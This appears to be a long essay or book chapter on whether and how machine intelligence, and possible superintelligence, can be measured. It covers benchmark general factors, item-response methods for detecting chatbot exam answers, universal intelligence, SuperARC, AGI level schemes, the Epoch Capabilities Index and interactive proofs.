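People who ask for a machine's IQ usually assume that all minds can be ranked, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model. In this model, AI starts out narrow, reaches the human level and then passes it. They reject the model because they think intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and there are an enormous number of possible goals and environments, with no correct way to list or weight them all.

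Their argument is easier to see with some invented scores.

| | Algebra | Factual recall | Reading a cluttered photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 95 | 95 | 30 |
| Human | 60 | 50 | 95 |

If the three tasks count equally, the machine is ahead by 73 to 68. If vision counts for half, the human is ahead by 75 to 62.5. Someone could defend either weighting, since human vision is very sophisticated and takes up much of most people's thinking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that whenever one formula gives a system a score on some scale of general intelligence, such as "3.56", another formula that is about equally plausible will give a very different result.

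They also object to using humans as the standard for intelligence. Language comes easily to us, but abstract logic doesn't, and we can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Another species would have chosen other tasks to test intelligence. They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses *familiar intelligence* and expect AI to have *strange intelligence*, which combines superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within a single domain.

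One bizarre mistake is weak evidence against high ability. Image classifiers can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. If minds could be ranked on a single line, such a mistake might be enough to place the classifier far below us. But humans fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that a brilliant result on one type of test doesn't show broad ability.

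This objection seems right about systems with mixed profiles, including every system whose "IQ" people have argued about, but it does less damage to the idea of superintelligence. If the machine in the table had also scored 99 on the photograph, it would be ahead of the human whatever weights we chose, and we wouldn't need a single scale to say so. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is unlikely, because as long as machines work differently from brains, people will probably remain better at something. The definition of superintelligence allows a few exceptions, since it requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains. But whether three exceptions count as a few depends on how finely we divide the domains, so the objection applies here too.

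### A general factor among models

Considerable evidence indicates that AI models, at least, can be ranked fairly well by one number. The method comes from Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Researchers can summarise such a pattern by finding the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between test takers. In people, this *general factor* typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

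Krakauer treated AI models as test-takers and analysed their scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that AI developers use. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

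The percentages depend on how many tests there are. If every pair of $K$ tests has the same correlation $r$, the general factor's share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}.$$

If every pair of four tests has a correlation of 0.90, a single factor explains 92.5% of the variance in scores. If the tests are uncorrelated, the share is still 25%, because each test contributes a quarter of the variance. A share of 90% on five benchmarks requires an average correlation of about 0.88, so the factor is strong even allowing for the small number of tests.

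A more serious problem is that the models come from different years. Suppose two old models score 20 and 30 on one test and 30 and 20 on another, while two new models score 80 and 90 on the first and 90 and 80 on the second. Within each generation, the model that is better at one test is worse at the other. Across all four models, the correlation between the tests is 0.95 because both new models beat both old ones on everything. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart in time will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark.

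Krakauer therefore repeated the analysis within shorter periods, using four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | General factor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The 92% comes from models released within about a year of one another, so progress over many years can't fully explain it. The fall to 64% coincides with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, and Krakauer suggests that depth of search and breadth of recall may be becoming separate abilities. But he says that four models are far too few to confirm this.

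Other analyses also find variation that the general factor doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a borderline second component, which is higher for models that are good at acting as agents but worse at vision and perhaps mathematics. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) concludes that one factor is enough for the benchmarks it covers, but still finds a slight trade-off between a common-sense benchmark and a truthfulness benchmark.

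It isn't clear what the general factor is. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern from a single capacity that would cause it, and psychologists have disputed for a century whether people have such a capacity. Models might score alike because they share a design, because they learned from much the same text, or because their developers aim at the same benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study by Ilić and Gignac in which the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, while the number of parameters explained only 25% of the variation in the factor. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems, and concluded that the scores show achievement rather than intelligence.

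None of this refutes Chilson and Schwitzgebel. Given a general factor among models, an observer can reasonably guess that a model which leads on four benchmarks will do well on a fifth, but the factor doesn't place humans on the same scale. Every model might be superb at recall and poor at reading photographs. The models could then be ranked perfectly against each other and still differ from people in the strange way the philosophers describe. To say that any score is superhuman, the observer needs human results on that task. Measures that don't use human norms avoid this difficulty, but they don't compare models with people.

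### Which questions the taker misses

Two takers with the same total may have missed quite different questions, and this can show whether one of them is a machine. *Item response theory*, which test designers use to study individual questions, estimates an ability for each taker and a difficulty for each question. In the simple version that *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) gives, a taker with ability $s$ answers a question of difficulty $d$ correctly with probability

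$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-d)}}.$$

If $s$ is 1, the taker has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2, so most mistakes should be on the hard questions. One way to measure departures from this pattern is to count the pairs of questions in which the taker missed the easier one and got the harder one right. With six questions ordered from easiest to hardest, someone who solves only the first three has no such pairs, while someone who solves only the last three has nine, the most possible for a total of three.

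In *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams*, Sorenson and Hanson (2024) used the theory to look for ChatGPT's answers among those of university students. ChatGPT's pattern of answers stood out after they fixed the ability scale using questions with a high success rate and refitted the results, although its average score did not distinguish it from the students. Inside Higher Ed reports that the version they tested, ChatGPT 3.5, got nearly every "difficult" question right and nearly every "easy" one wrong. With the threshold set low enough to catch every ChatGPT paper, the method wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of students on most of the 20 exams.

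Florida State University's *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used* describes this as almost 100% accuracy, which is too generous. If ten students in a class of 200 copied from ChatGPT, a detector that caught all ten but had a 10% false-alarm rate would also flag 19 of the 190 honest students. Only about a third of the flagged papers would be ChatGPT's, so a flag would justify a closer look but not a punishment.

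Later chatbots also left a recognisable pattern. Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each take two tests 20 times: a 22-question school chemistry test and part of a university entrance exam. When chatbots supplied 5% of the test papers, all three differed clearly from the students on every measure of misfit. The chatbots also differed from one another, so an examiner can't rely on one pattern to detect them all.

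Strugatski and Alexandron give no accuracy for individual papers, and a clear difference between two groups may still leave many papers that could belong to either. Twenty runs of one chatbot are also much more alike than twenty students, so the result generalises less than the tiny p-values suggest. The method looks for unusual patterns, so it works less well when many papers share the same one. When chatbots wrote 25% of the papers, most of the differences disappeared.

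Zeinfeld and colleagues reversed the method to find the questions that separate chatbots from people. They used the same chemistry test and the whole quantitative section of the entrance exam, and added GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to the three older chatbots. For each question, they compared chatbots with students who had done equally well on the rest of the test.

On the chemistry test, the raw differences between chatbots and students were large in both directions. Question 20 was answered correctly in every chatbot paper and by 55% of students, and question 22 in 24% of chatbot papers and by 66% of students. Two chemistry experts examined the questions flagged by the statistical analysis. Chatbots tended to do better where the answer followed from a formal rule, and they avoided some traps based on common misconceptions. Students did better when they had to interpret a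 diagram, notice what a phrase implied, or do a calculation with many steps.

To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. A simpler, widely used method repeatedly flagged differences that couldn't be real. Their preferred method, based on logistic regression, produced no false alarms on the entrance exam and few on the chemistry test. The worst of those came from three questions that barely separated strong students from weak ones, and the researchers recommend leaving such questions out.

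Because of these patterns, a human test can lead to an upper bound on ability that is too low. Some human tests save time by stopping once the taker has missed several questions in a row, on the assumption that the taker would miss the harder ones too. A taker like ChatGPT 3.5, which missed easy questions and solved difficult ones, would never reach the questions it could answer.

### Papers without mistakes

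If a test taker makes no mistakes, there is no pattern of mistakes to analyse. In spring 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, gave 86 students a take-home midterm that they were supposed to complete without notes. The average was 96 out of 100, and about 40 papers were perfect. He reported averages of 65 to 80 on his earlier midterms, which were easier. The 59 students who completed the course averaged 95.7 on the midterm and 48.8 on the final exam, which he held in person.

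Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, found a correlation of only 0.06 between those 59 students' scores on the two exams. When they simulated classes in which nobody cheated but anxiety, a harder final and similar effects lowered the scores, the correlation was usually between 0.4 and 0.7. Those effects therefore do not explain the low correlation. AI-written answers would, but so would a final that tested largely different knowledge, and the scores are not enough to tell which it was or which students, if any, had help.

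The answers were more revealing than the marks. Many students had proved one result with the same convoluted argument by contradiction instead of the standard short, direct proof, and ChatGPT produced that argument when Serrano gave it his questions. A multiple-choice exam has no proofs to compare. Because a well-prepared student can also get everything right, *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) proposes a way to make the machine err. For each question with a picture, the examiner secretly picks one wrong answer at random and alters the picture slightly so that an AI assistant is more likely to choose that answer.

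Suppose an honest student would pick the secret answer 10% of the time, and an assistant falls for the trap 50% of the time. A paper with the secret answer to ten out of 20 questions then favours copying over honesty by

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.1}\right)^{10} \left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^{10} \approx 27{,}000$$

to one, if the questions are independent. The method is meant for students who copy from an assistant through much of the exam without checking, and it won't catch someone who notices the wrong answers and corrects them. It also depends on the assistant being fooled. A machine that sees through every altered picture hands in a perfect paper, and so does the best student in the class.

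## Measures that span many domains

Exams and IQ tests consist of tasks that people chose for other people, and people can get top marks on them. Some researchers have tried to avoid both limits by scoring a system on a far wider range of tasks. The broadest of these scores covers every task a computer could set.

### All environments at once

The AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed that score in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They reduced psychologists' many definitions of intelligence to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An *agent* here is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is anything that returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. The agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as it can, so an environment can represent a game, a puzzle or an exam. In one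 of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a dollar whenever it is right. It should always guess one head if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, a good agent would notice after some rounds and change its guess.

The *universal intelligence* of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

The set $E$ contains every environment $\mu$ that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine*. The formula multiplies each expected reward by $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and adds the results. Each extra bit of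 complexity therefore halves an environment's weight.

The table works through the sum as if only three environments existed. All the complexities and rewards are invented.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Simple learner | Learner with memory | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for pressing "up" | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reward for alternating "up" and "down" | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
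| Chess | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.1250** | **0.1406** | **0.0002** |

The learner with memory beats the simple one because it can relate each press to the one before. The chess program comes last despite playing chess perfectly. Legg and Hutter also rate Deep Blue low, because it would fail to exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. The measure therefore rewards breadth, which the definition of superintelligence also requires. Scores can also exceed human level. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that weighs every environment it might be in and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward.

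The weights are the most debatable part. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight and justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. If simple environments carry the most weight, an agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

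The environments that matter to us may have almost no weight in the measure. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. In their survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter suggest partly fixing this by measuring how long a description of each environment would be for someone who already had background knowledge, such as Wikipedia. Chess would then be simple, because its rules are in Wikipedia. The measure would better reflect performance in our world, but it would bring back some of the human perspective it was meant to avoid.

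### A ranking that depends on the reference machine

Changing the reference machine can greatly change how much weight universal intelligence gives an environment. A fixed program can translate programs for the old machine into programs for the new one, so no environment's complexity rises by more than the length of that translator. A few extra bits hardly matter for long strings of data, but universal intelligence uses complexity as a negative exponent of 2, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

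Suppose a new machine has a one-bit instruction that means "chess", while the two button games now take 14 and 16 bits. Each complexity has changed by only 11 bits, but this can change a weight by a factor of $2^{11}$, or 2,048. The chess program now scores 0.5 and both learners score less than 0.0001, although the three agents themselves have not changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could shift like this. They suggested restricting the choice to simple reference machines, and expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a suitable choice of reference machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or the score of any agent that a computer can run arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

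In their proof, Leike and Hutter pick an arbitrary policy, such as always pressing "left", and give a huge weight to one environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy. The first time the agent does anything else, all rewards stop for ever. An agent that presses "left" without thinking never triggers this trap, while one that explores soon does.

These machines are contrived, and no examiner would choose one by accident. But nobody has found an agreed way to identify the natural machines, so an examiner can't just declare hers the right one. She can still try several simple machines and see whether the ranking changes. A system that scored higher than another in every environment would rank above it on every machine.

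### Attempts to run the test

Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general. To find the shortest program that produces a given result, we would have to rule out every shorter one, and the halting problem can prevent this. Any program we do find gives an upper limit on the complexity, but a shorter one might exist.

One way round this is to count running time as well as length. The computer scientist Leonid Levin's version of complexity adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length, so a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of $20 + \log_2 1{,}024 = 30$ bits. A search can then stop running any program that takes too long. José Hernández-Orallo used this measure in the C-Test, a set of sequence puzzles like those in IQ tests, in which the intended answer is always much simpler than the alternatives. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave reasonable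 results with people, but object that its puzzles are passive, because nothing the test-taker does affects what comes next.

The *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient*, which Legg and Veness (2011) developed in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tests agents in interactive environments without computing complexity. The tester generates random programs in a very small programming language, each of which acts as an environment. If coin flips determine each bit, a particular 10-bit program comes up with probability $2^{-10}$. Simple environments therefore already appear as often as the formula requires, so the tester only has to average the agent's rewards. In Legg and Veness's experiments, agents ranked roughly as a researcher would expect, with random choice at the bottom, simple learning programs above it, and a computable approximation of AIXI at the top.

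This kind of sampling works for software, which can play for as long as the tester likes. Suppose two agents have true averages of 0.60 and 0.61, and rewards vary between environments with a standard deviation of 0.5. If each agent gets its own random sample, the tester needs about 20,000 environments per agent for the gap to be twice its standard error. More efficient sampling can reduce that number, but no human volunteer will play thousands of random games. Without human scores, testers can use the quotient to rank programs against one another but not to show that any of them is superhuman.

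Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed their *anytime intelligence test* (2010) for people, animals and machines. It starts with very simple environments and a fast pace, then adjusts both to the test-taker's performance. The examiner can stop the test at any time and get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. They also balanced penalties and rewards in the environments so that an agent acting at random should score about zero.

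In 2011 Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including both designers, gave a simplified version of the test to people and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation. The test-taker moved between a few connected cells. One character left rewards and another left penalties, so the best strategy was to work out how they moved and follow the one leaving rewards. The people and the algorithm scored about the same.

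Nobody concluded from this that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. The program could not have read the instructions given to the people. If people and a simple table of rewards produce the same scores on these environments, a score gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 between them. A machine that outscored every participant would have done well at following a character between cells, which is little reason to call it more intelligent than a person.

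The experiment was small and used very simple environments, so it can't refute universal intelligence, which covers all environments. But it does suggest that a practical sample of environments may leave out most of what people are good at. Language, knowledge of the physical world and experience of other people don't help in an environment generated by a random short program. Legg and Hutter had already written that the human brain is quite specialised for our own senses, and that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later proposed choosing environments that contain other intelligent agents, which would make the test more relevant to people. The tester would then have to decide which agents to include.

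### SuperARC and the ideal predictor

*SuperARC*, a more recent test from the same mathematical tradition, requires AI models to find short explanations for sequences. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues published it as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Communications* in 2026, with "superintelligence" in the title. Someone who understands the sequence 0101010101 can write "repeat 01 five times" and predict the next digit, whereas copying it out shows no understanding. Compression and prediction are therefore closely linked, and the paper offers a proof that they are equivalent.

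To score an answer, the researchers must estimate complexity. For short strings, they run a huge number of tiny programs and count how often each string comes out. A string produced by one program in eight has a complexity of about $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits, and a string produced by one in 1,024 has about 10 bits. They cut longer strings into blocks and add up the values for the distinct blocks, plus the logarithm of how often each occurs. A 10-bit block that occurs eight times adds $10 + \log_2 8 = 13$ bits to the total instead of 80. This approach, known as CTM/BDM, can miss patterns that cross block boundaries, and changing the block size can change the ranking of sequences.

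In one of the study's tasks, three specialist forecasting programs had to predict the last digit of binary sequences. On highly structured sequences, the best program was right 70% of the time and the other two barely 50%, which is no better than guessing. In another task, ChatGPT had to write code that generated number sequences in seven programming languages, and most of its correct programs just printed the sequence.

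For the main score, models had to find a formula for each of 100 short binary sequences. The score is

$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}.$$

Here $\rho_1$ is the share of sequences for which the model found a genuine formula, $\rho_2$ is the share for which it only listed the positions of the 1s, and $\rho_3$ is the share it copied out. Wrong answers add nothing to the score. Each $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the answers are simpler than the sequences they reproduce. Copying gives a $\delta_3$ of about 0.76, so a model that copies everything scores 0.0076.

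| System | Genuine formulas | Lists of positions | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM/BDM (the reference method) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| Qwen | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Newer models often did worse than older ones. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), which announced the preprint, takes a similar decline as a sign that developers are aiming at human-centred tests to make their models look intelligent. In it, the psychologist Gary Marcus says the results fit his long-standing view that language models aren't moving towards real intelligence.

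The senior researcher, Hector Zenil, explained the name in the Nautilus interview *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). He regards a superintelligence as a system that is flawless at extracting the key features of data and predicting whatever can be predicted, an ideal that humans fall short of by definition. The mathematics of randomness describes this ideal, so in his view the test doesn't depend on what humans are good at, and an examiner can always make the sequences more complex.

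That is a much narrower idea of superintelligence than greatly exceeding the best humans in virtually all domains. It is also more demanding, because perfect compression is uncomputable, so no machine could achieve it for every sequence. A system could be far better than any scientist and still miss the shortest formula for many strings. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that a system could excel at SuperARC yet completely lack common sense, social intelligence and goal-directed behaviour.

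CTM/BDM, in the top row of the table, gets a perfect score "by design", as the paper puts it, because the same method is also the standard used for scoring. It relies partly on a stored table of which tiny programs produce which short strings, and it can't hold a conversation or plan a journey. A perfect score is therefore not enough to show superintelligence. Legg and Hutter mention the same difficulty with earlier compression tests, since it was unclear whether a powerful compressor would become a general-purpose intelligence.

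The zeros are no easier to interpret. Any current language model can copy out a short string of digits, which would score 0.0076, so a model that gets all 100 wrong has done worse than it could have with no insight. It probably tried formulas and made mistakes, or understood the request differently. The researchers deliberately used the simplest possible prompt to avoid helping the models. A fall from 0.007 to 0.000 between versions may therefore mean only that the newer model stopped copying and tried something harder. The models scored much better on sequences of whole numbers. The researchers attributed this to memorised formulas and left those sequences out of the main score. The explanation may be right, but they could have tested it by making up new whole-number sequences from unfamiliar rules.

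The scoring also seems to penalise the right answer for random strings. A random string has no description much shorter than itself, so copying it out is as good as any answer can be, yet copying earns less than a hundredth of a point. The marking therefore contradicts the theory behind the test for any of the 100 sequences that are random.

Finally, the comparison includes no humans. The researchers don't necessarily expect people to do well on such tasks. A mathematician who copied out every sequence would score below ChatGPT-4.5, but that wouldn't make ChatGPT-4.5 the better mathematician. SuperARC may be a useful test of how well models find hidden rules in short strings, but a score on it, high or low, is weak evidence of whether a system is more intelligent than people. Nautilus opens its interview with Zenil by raising a 60-year-old mathematical problem for which ChatGPT had recently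 supplied the main idea. Zenil replied that such systems are no longer pure language models, because developers have connected them to symbolic tools.

### New to whom?

Another proposal replaces the ideal predictor with a real observer. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system *open-ended* if its outputs remain both novel and learnable from an observer's point of view. The outputs might be designs, proofs or game strategies. The observer studies the first $t$ of them and then tries to predict output number $T$, with an expected error of $\ell(t, T)$. The outputs are *novel* if, however many the observer has studied, later ones always become harder to predict than earlier ones. They are *learnable* if studying more of them reduces the error:

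$$\ell(t', T) < \ell(t, T) \quad \text{whenever } t < t' < T.$$

Suppose a mathematician reads the first ten proofs in a series and tries to predict which method each later proof will use. She is wrong 30% of the time around the 20th proof and 60% of the time around the 40th, so the later proofs are increasingly unlike those she has read. After reading the first 30 proofs, she is wrong only 35% of the time around the 40th, so reading more of the series helps her predict it. If both trends continue, the series is open-ended for her. A series of random digits is not open-ended, because she will be wrong 90% of the time however many digits she has seen.

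The definition depends on the observer, and Hughes and colleagues treat this as a strength. In their example, a system designs a series of aircraft. An engineering student may find the designs new and instructive. A mouse can't learn anything from them, and a far more advanced alien might find nothing new in them.

For detection, the choice of observer matters a great deal. A good lecturer can be open-ended for a first-year student for months without being superhuman. Output that keeps surprising and teaching the best experts in a field, even when they have everything the field has published, is much stronger evidence. But the scientific community has been open-ended for its own members for centuries, so an examiner would also have to look at how fast the experts learn from the output. A single source that taught them as much in a month as their colleagues had in ten years would be hard to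 explain as one human being, though it might still be a large hidden team.

Behaviour can also be novel without being good. A program could invent more and more elaborate ways to lose at chess, and an observer could learn each one. Hughes and colleagues allow the observer to choose what to predict, and so what counts as interesting, but then the observer has to make some of the judgments that the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

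The criterion can also miss a superintelligence. If its proofs were too advanced for the experts to learn from, the system would not count as open-ended. A superintelligence would pass if it explained itself well, but could otherwise look like a source of noise. Failing the test therefore puts no upper limit on a system's ability. This is a gap in a test for systems more capable than the observer, although the experts might still notice that something the system produced worked, even if they couldn't understand how.

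### Grades, profiles and an index

Other schemes start from tasks that people care about. The "Levels of AGI" scheme of Morris and colleagues, which put Stockfish above AlphaGo, grades performance by comparing it with skilled adults. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
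| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

The scheme grades each system either as narrow, on a single task or set of tasks, or as general, on a wide range of mental tasks that includes learning new skills. It calls a general system at level 5 artificial superintelligence.

The separate grade for generality prevents a chess engine from counting as a superintelligence. But the scheme has no fixed list of tasks, and the grade depends on how an examiner combines the results. Suppose a system outperforms every human on six tasks out of ten and only matches unskilled people on the other four. It would be graded superhuman if a general grade requires the matching level of performance on most tasks, but only emerging if it requires that level on all of them. The grade is also a rank, like an IQ score, and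 Level 5 has no minimum margin, so a system slightly better than the best human at everything would get the same grade as one that was vastly better.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, lists ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory and speed, and scores each out of 10. A system that matches a well-educated adult on all ten scores 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with almost nothing for storing new long-term memories. The separate scores show how uneven a system's abilities are, which a single total would hide.

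The profile can't detect superintelligence, because it stops at the level of an educated adult. A system that could outperform every mathematician would get the same 10 points for mathematics as one that could work at the level of a good undergraduate. A low total also doesn't rule out superhuman ability in one area. A perfect calculator with no memory could be superhuman at arithmetic and have a total close to zero.

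Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* has no such fixed maximum. It combines dozens of benchmarks, many of which only a few models have taken. It applies item response theory to whole benchmarks, with a capability $C_m$ for each model $m$ and a difficulty $D_b$ for each benchmark $b$. The expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $\alpha_b$ describes how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together.

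This can link two models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and a third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If $\alpha_b$ is 1 for both benchmarks, the third model's capability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 4 units more difficult. A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so the new model is 4 units ahead of the old one. The formula also predicts that the old model would score about 2% on the hard benchmark.

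The method resembles the chain of matches that connects the best chess engines to programs that people could sometimes beat, and it depends on a similar assumption. If the third model had special training for the hard benchmark, that benchmark looks easier than it is and the new model is underrated. With many linking models, such errors partly cancel out, unless all the recent models have had the same kind of training. Several analyses suggest that one general factor explains most of the variation between models, and to the extent that it does, it is reasonable to assume a single capability.

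The index has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It therefore makes no sense to call a model at 150 "15% more capable" than one at 130. If the statistical model behind the index is right, any 10-point gain multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by the same factor. Equal steps in IQ have no such meaning, and the scores' resemblance to IQ scores is accidental.

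The scale includes people only if they take the same benchmarks. An examiner could give the best specialists in each field that field's benchmarks under stated conditions. The formula would then give each specialist a capability on those benchmarks, and a model well above all of them would be superhuman at those kinds of tasks. A single human value for the whole index would be less meaningful, because the index assumes that one number describes ability in every field, and this is much less accurate for a chemist or a programmer than for an AI model.

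The scale also becomes unreliable as models approach full marks. When $\alpha_b = 1$, moving from 50% to 91% adds 2.3 units of capability, and so does moving from 99% to 99.9%. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the second gain is nine answers. If the answer key is wrong on ten questions, a perfect system scores 99% and looks 2.3 units weaker than an equally capable one that has memorised nine of the wrong answers. Epoch AI can extend the scale by adding harder benchmarks, but only if someone can write the questions and knows the answers.

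## Tests whose answers the examiner does not know

An examiner can set questions she can't answer herself if she can check the replies. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Computer scientists have worked out what kinds of problems a weak examiner can check, and the range is much wider than the sudoku example suggests.

### Catching a bluffer

Two networks of dots and lines are *isomorphic* if moving the dots around can turn one into the other. A solver can prove that two networks are isomorphic by listing which dot corresponds to which. Proving that they aren't is harder, because the examiner would have to rule out every possible matching, and for 20 dots there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$.

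In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a much stronger solver to convince her. The examiner secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks, shuffles its dots and shows the solver the result. The solver has to say which network she started from. If the networks really differ, a strong enough solver can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy could equally well have come from either, so a bluffer can only guess. The chance of surviving 20 rounds by guessing is

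$$2^{-20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

Twenty correct answers are therefore overwhelming evidence that the networks differ, even though the examiner has seen no argument that they do. Someone who can't tell two wines apart can use the same method to test whether a friend can.

This is an *interactive proof*. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that a solver can convince an examiner who has a coin and a modest amount of time on exactly those yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with a modest amount of memory, however long it runs. ("Modest" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) The theorem is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of questions on which the examiner can be convinced and PSPACE is the class that the computer can settle. These questions include who wins from a given position in the board game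 Hex, on a board of any size, even one too large for the examiner to read through every line of play.

The proof relies on random spot checks. Suppose a solver claims that the values of $f(x,y) = x + y + xy$ add up to 5 when $x$ and $y$ can each be 0 or 1. The examiner asks for the total over $y$ alone, with $x$ left as a variable. The honest reply is $g(x) = 3x + 1$, and $g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 4 = 5$. A cheat who had claimed 6 would have to send a different line, such as $4x + 1$. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so if the examiner picks $x$ at random from a million numbers, the false line is almost certain to have the wrong value there. She repeats the step for $y$ and then only has to evaluate $f$ once. Adding the four values would be quicker in this example, but with 100 variables there are $2^{100}$ values to add and only 100 rounds of questions.

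A solver who passes has shown the claim is true, but the examiner still doesn't know who or what solved the problem, how long it took, or whether a human could have done it. An ordinary laptop can tell most pairs of 20-dot networks apart in a moment, so it could pass a million rounds without being intelligent. The method also needs a question with a precise mathematical form, which "Is this drug safe?" doesn't have.

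### Rediscovering relativity

Some of the most impressive human achievements are new theories rather than answers to precise questions. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, propose giving a system everything people knew before a breakthrough such as special relativity, to see whether it reaches the same theory or a formally equivalent one. The examiner has an answer key but must be sure the system has never seen it.

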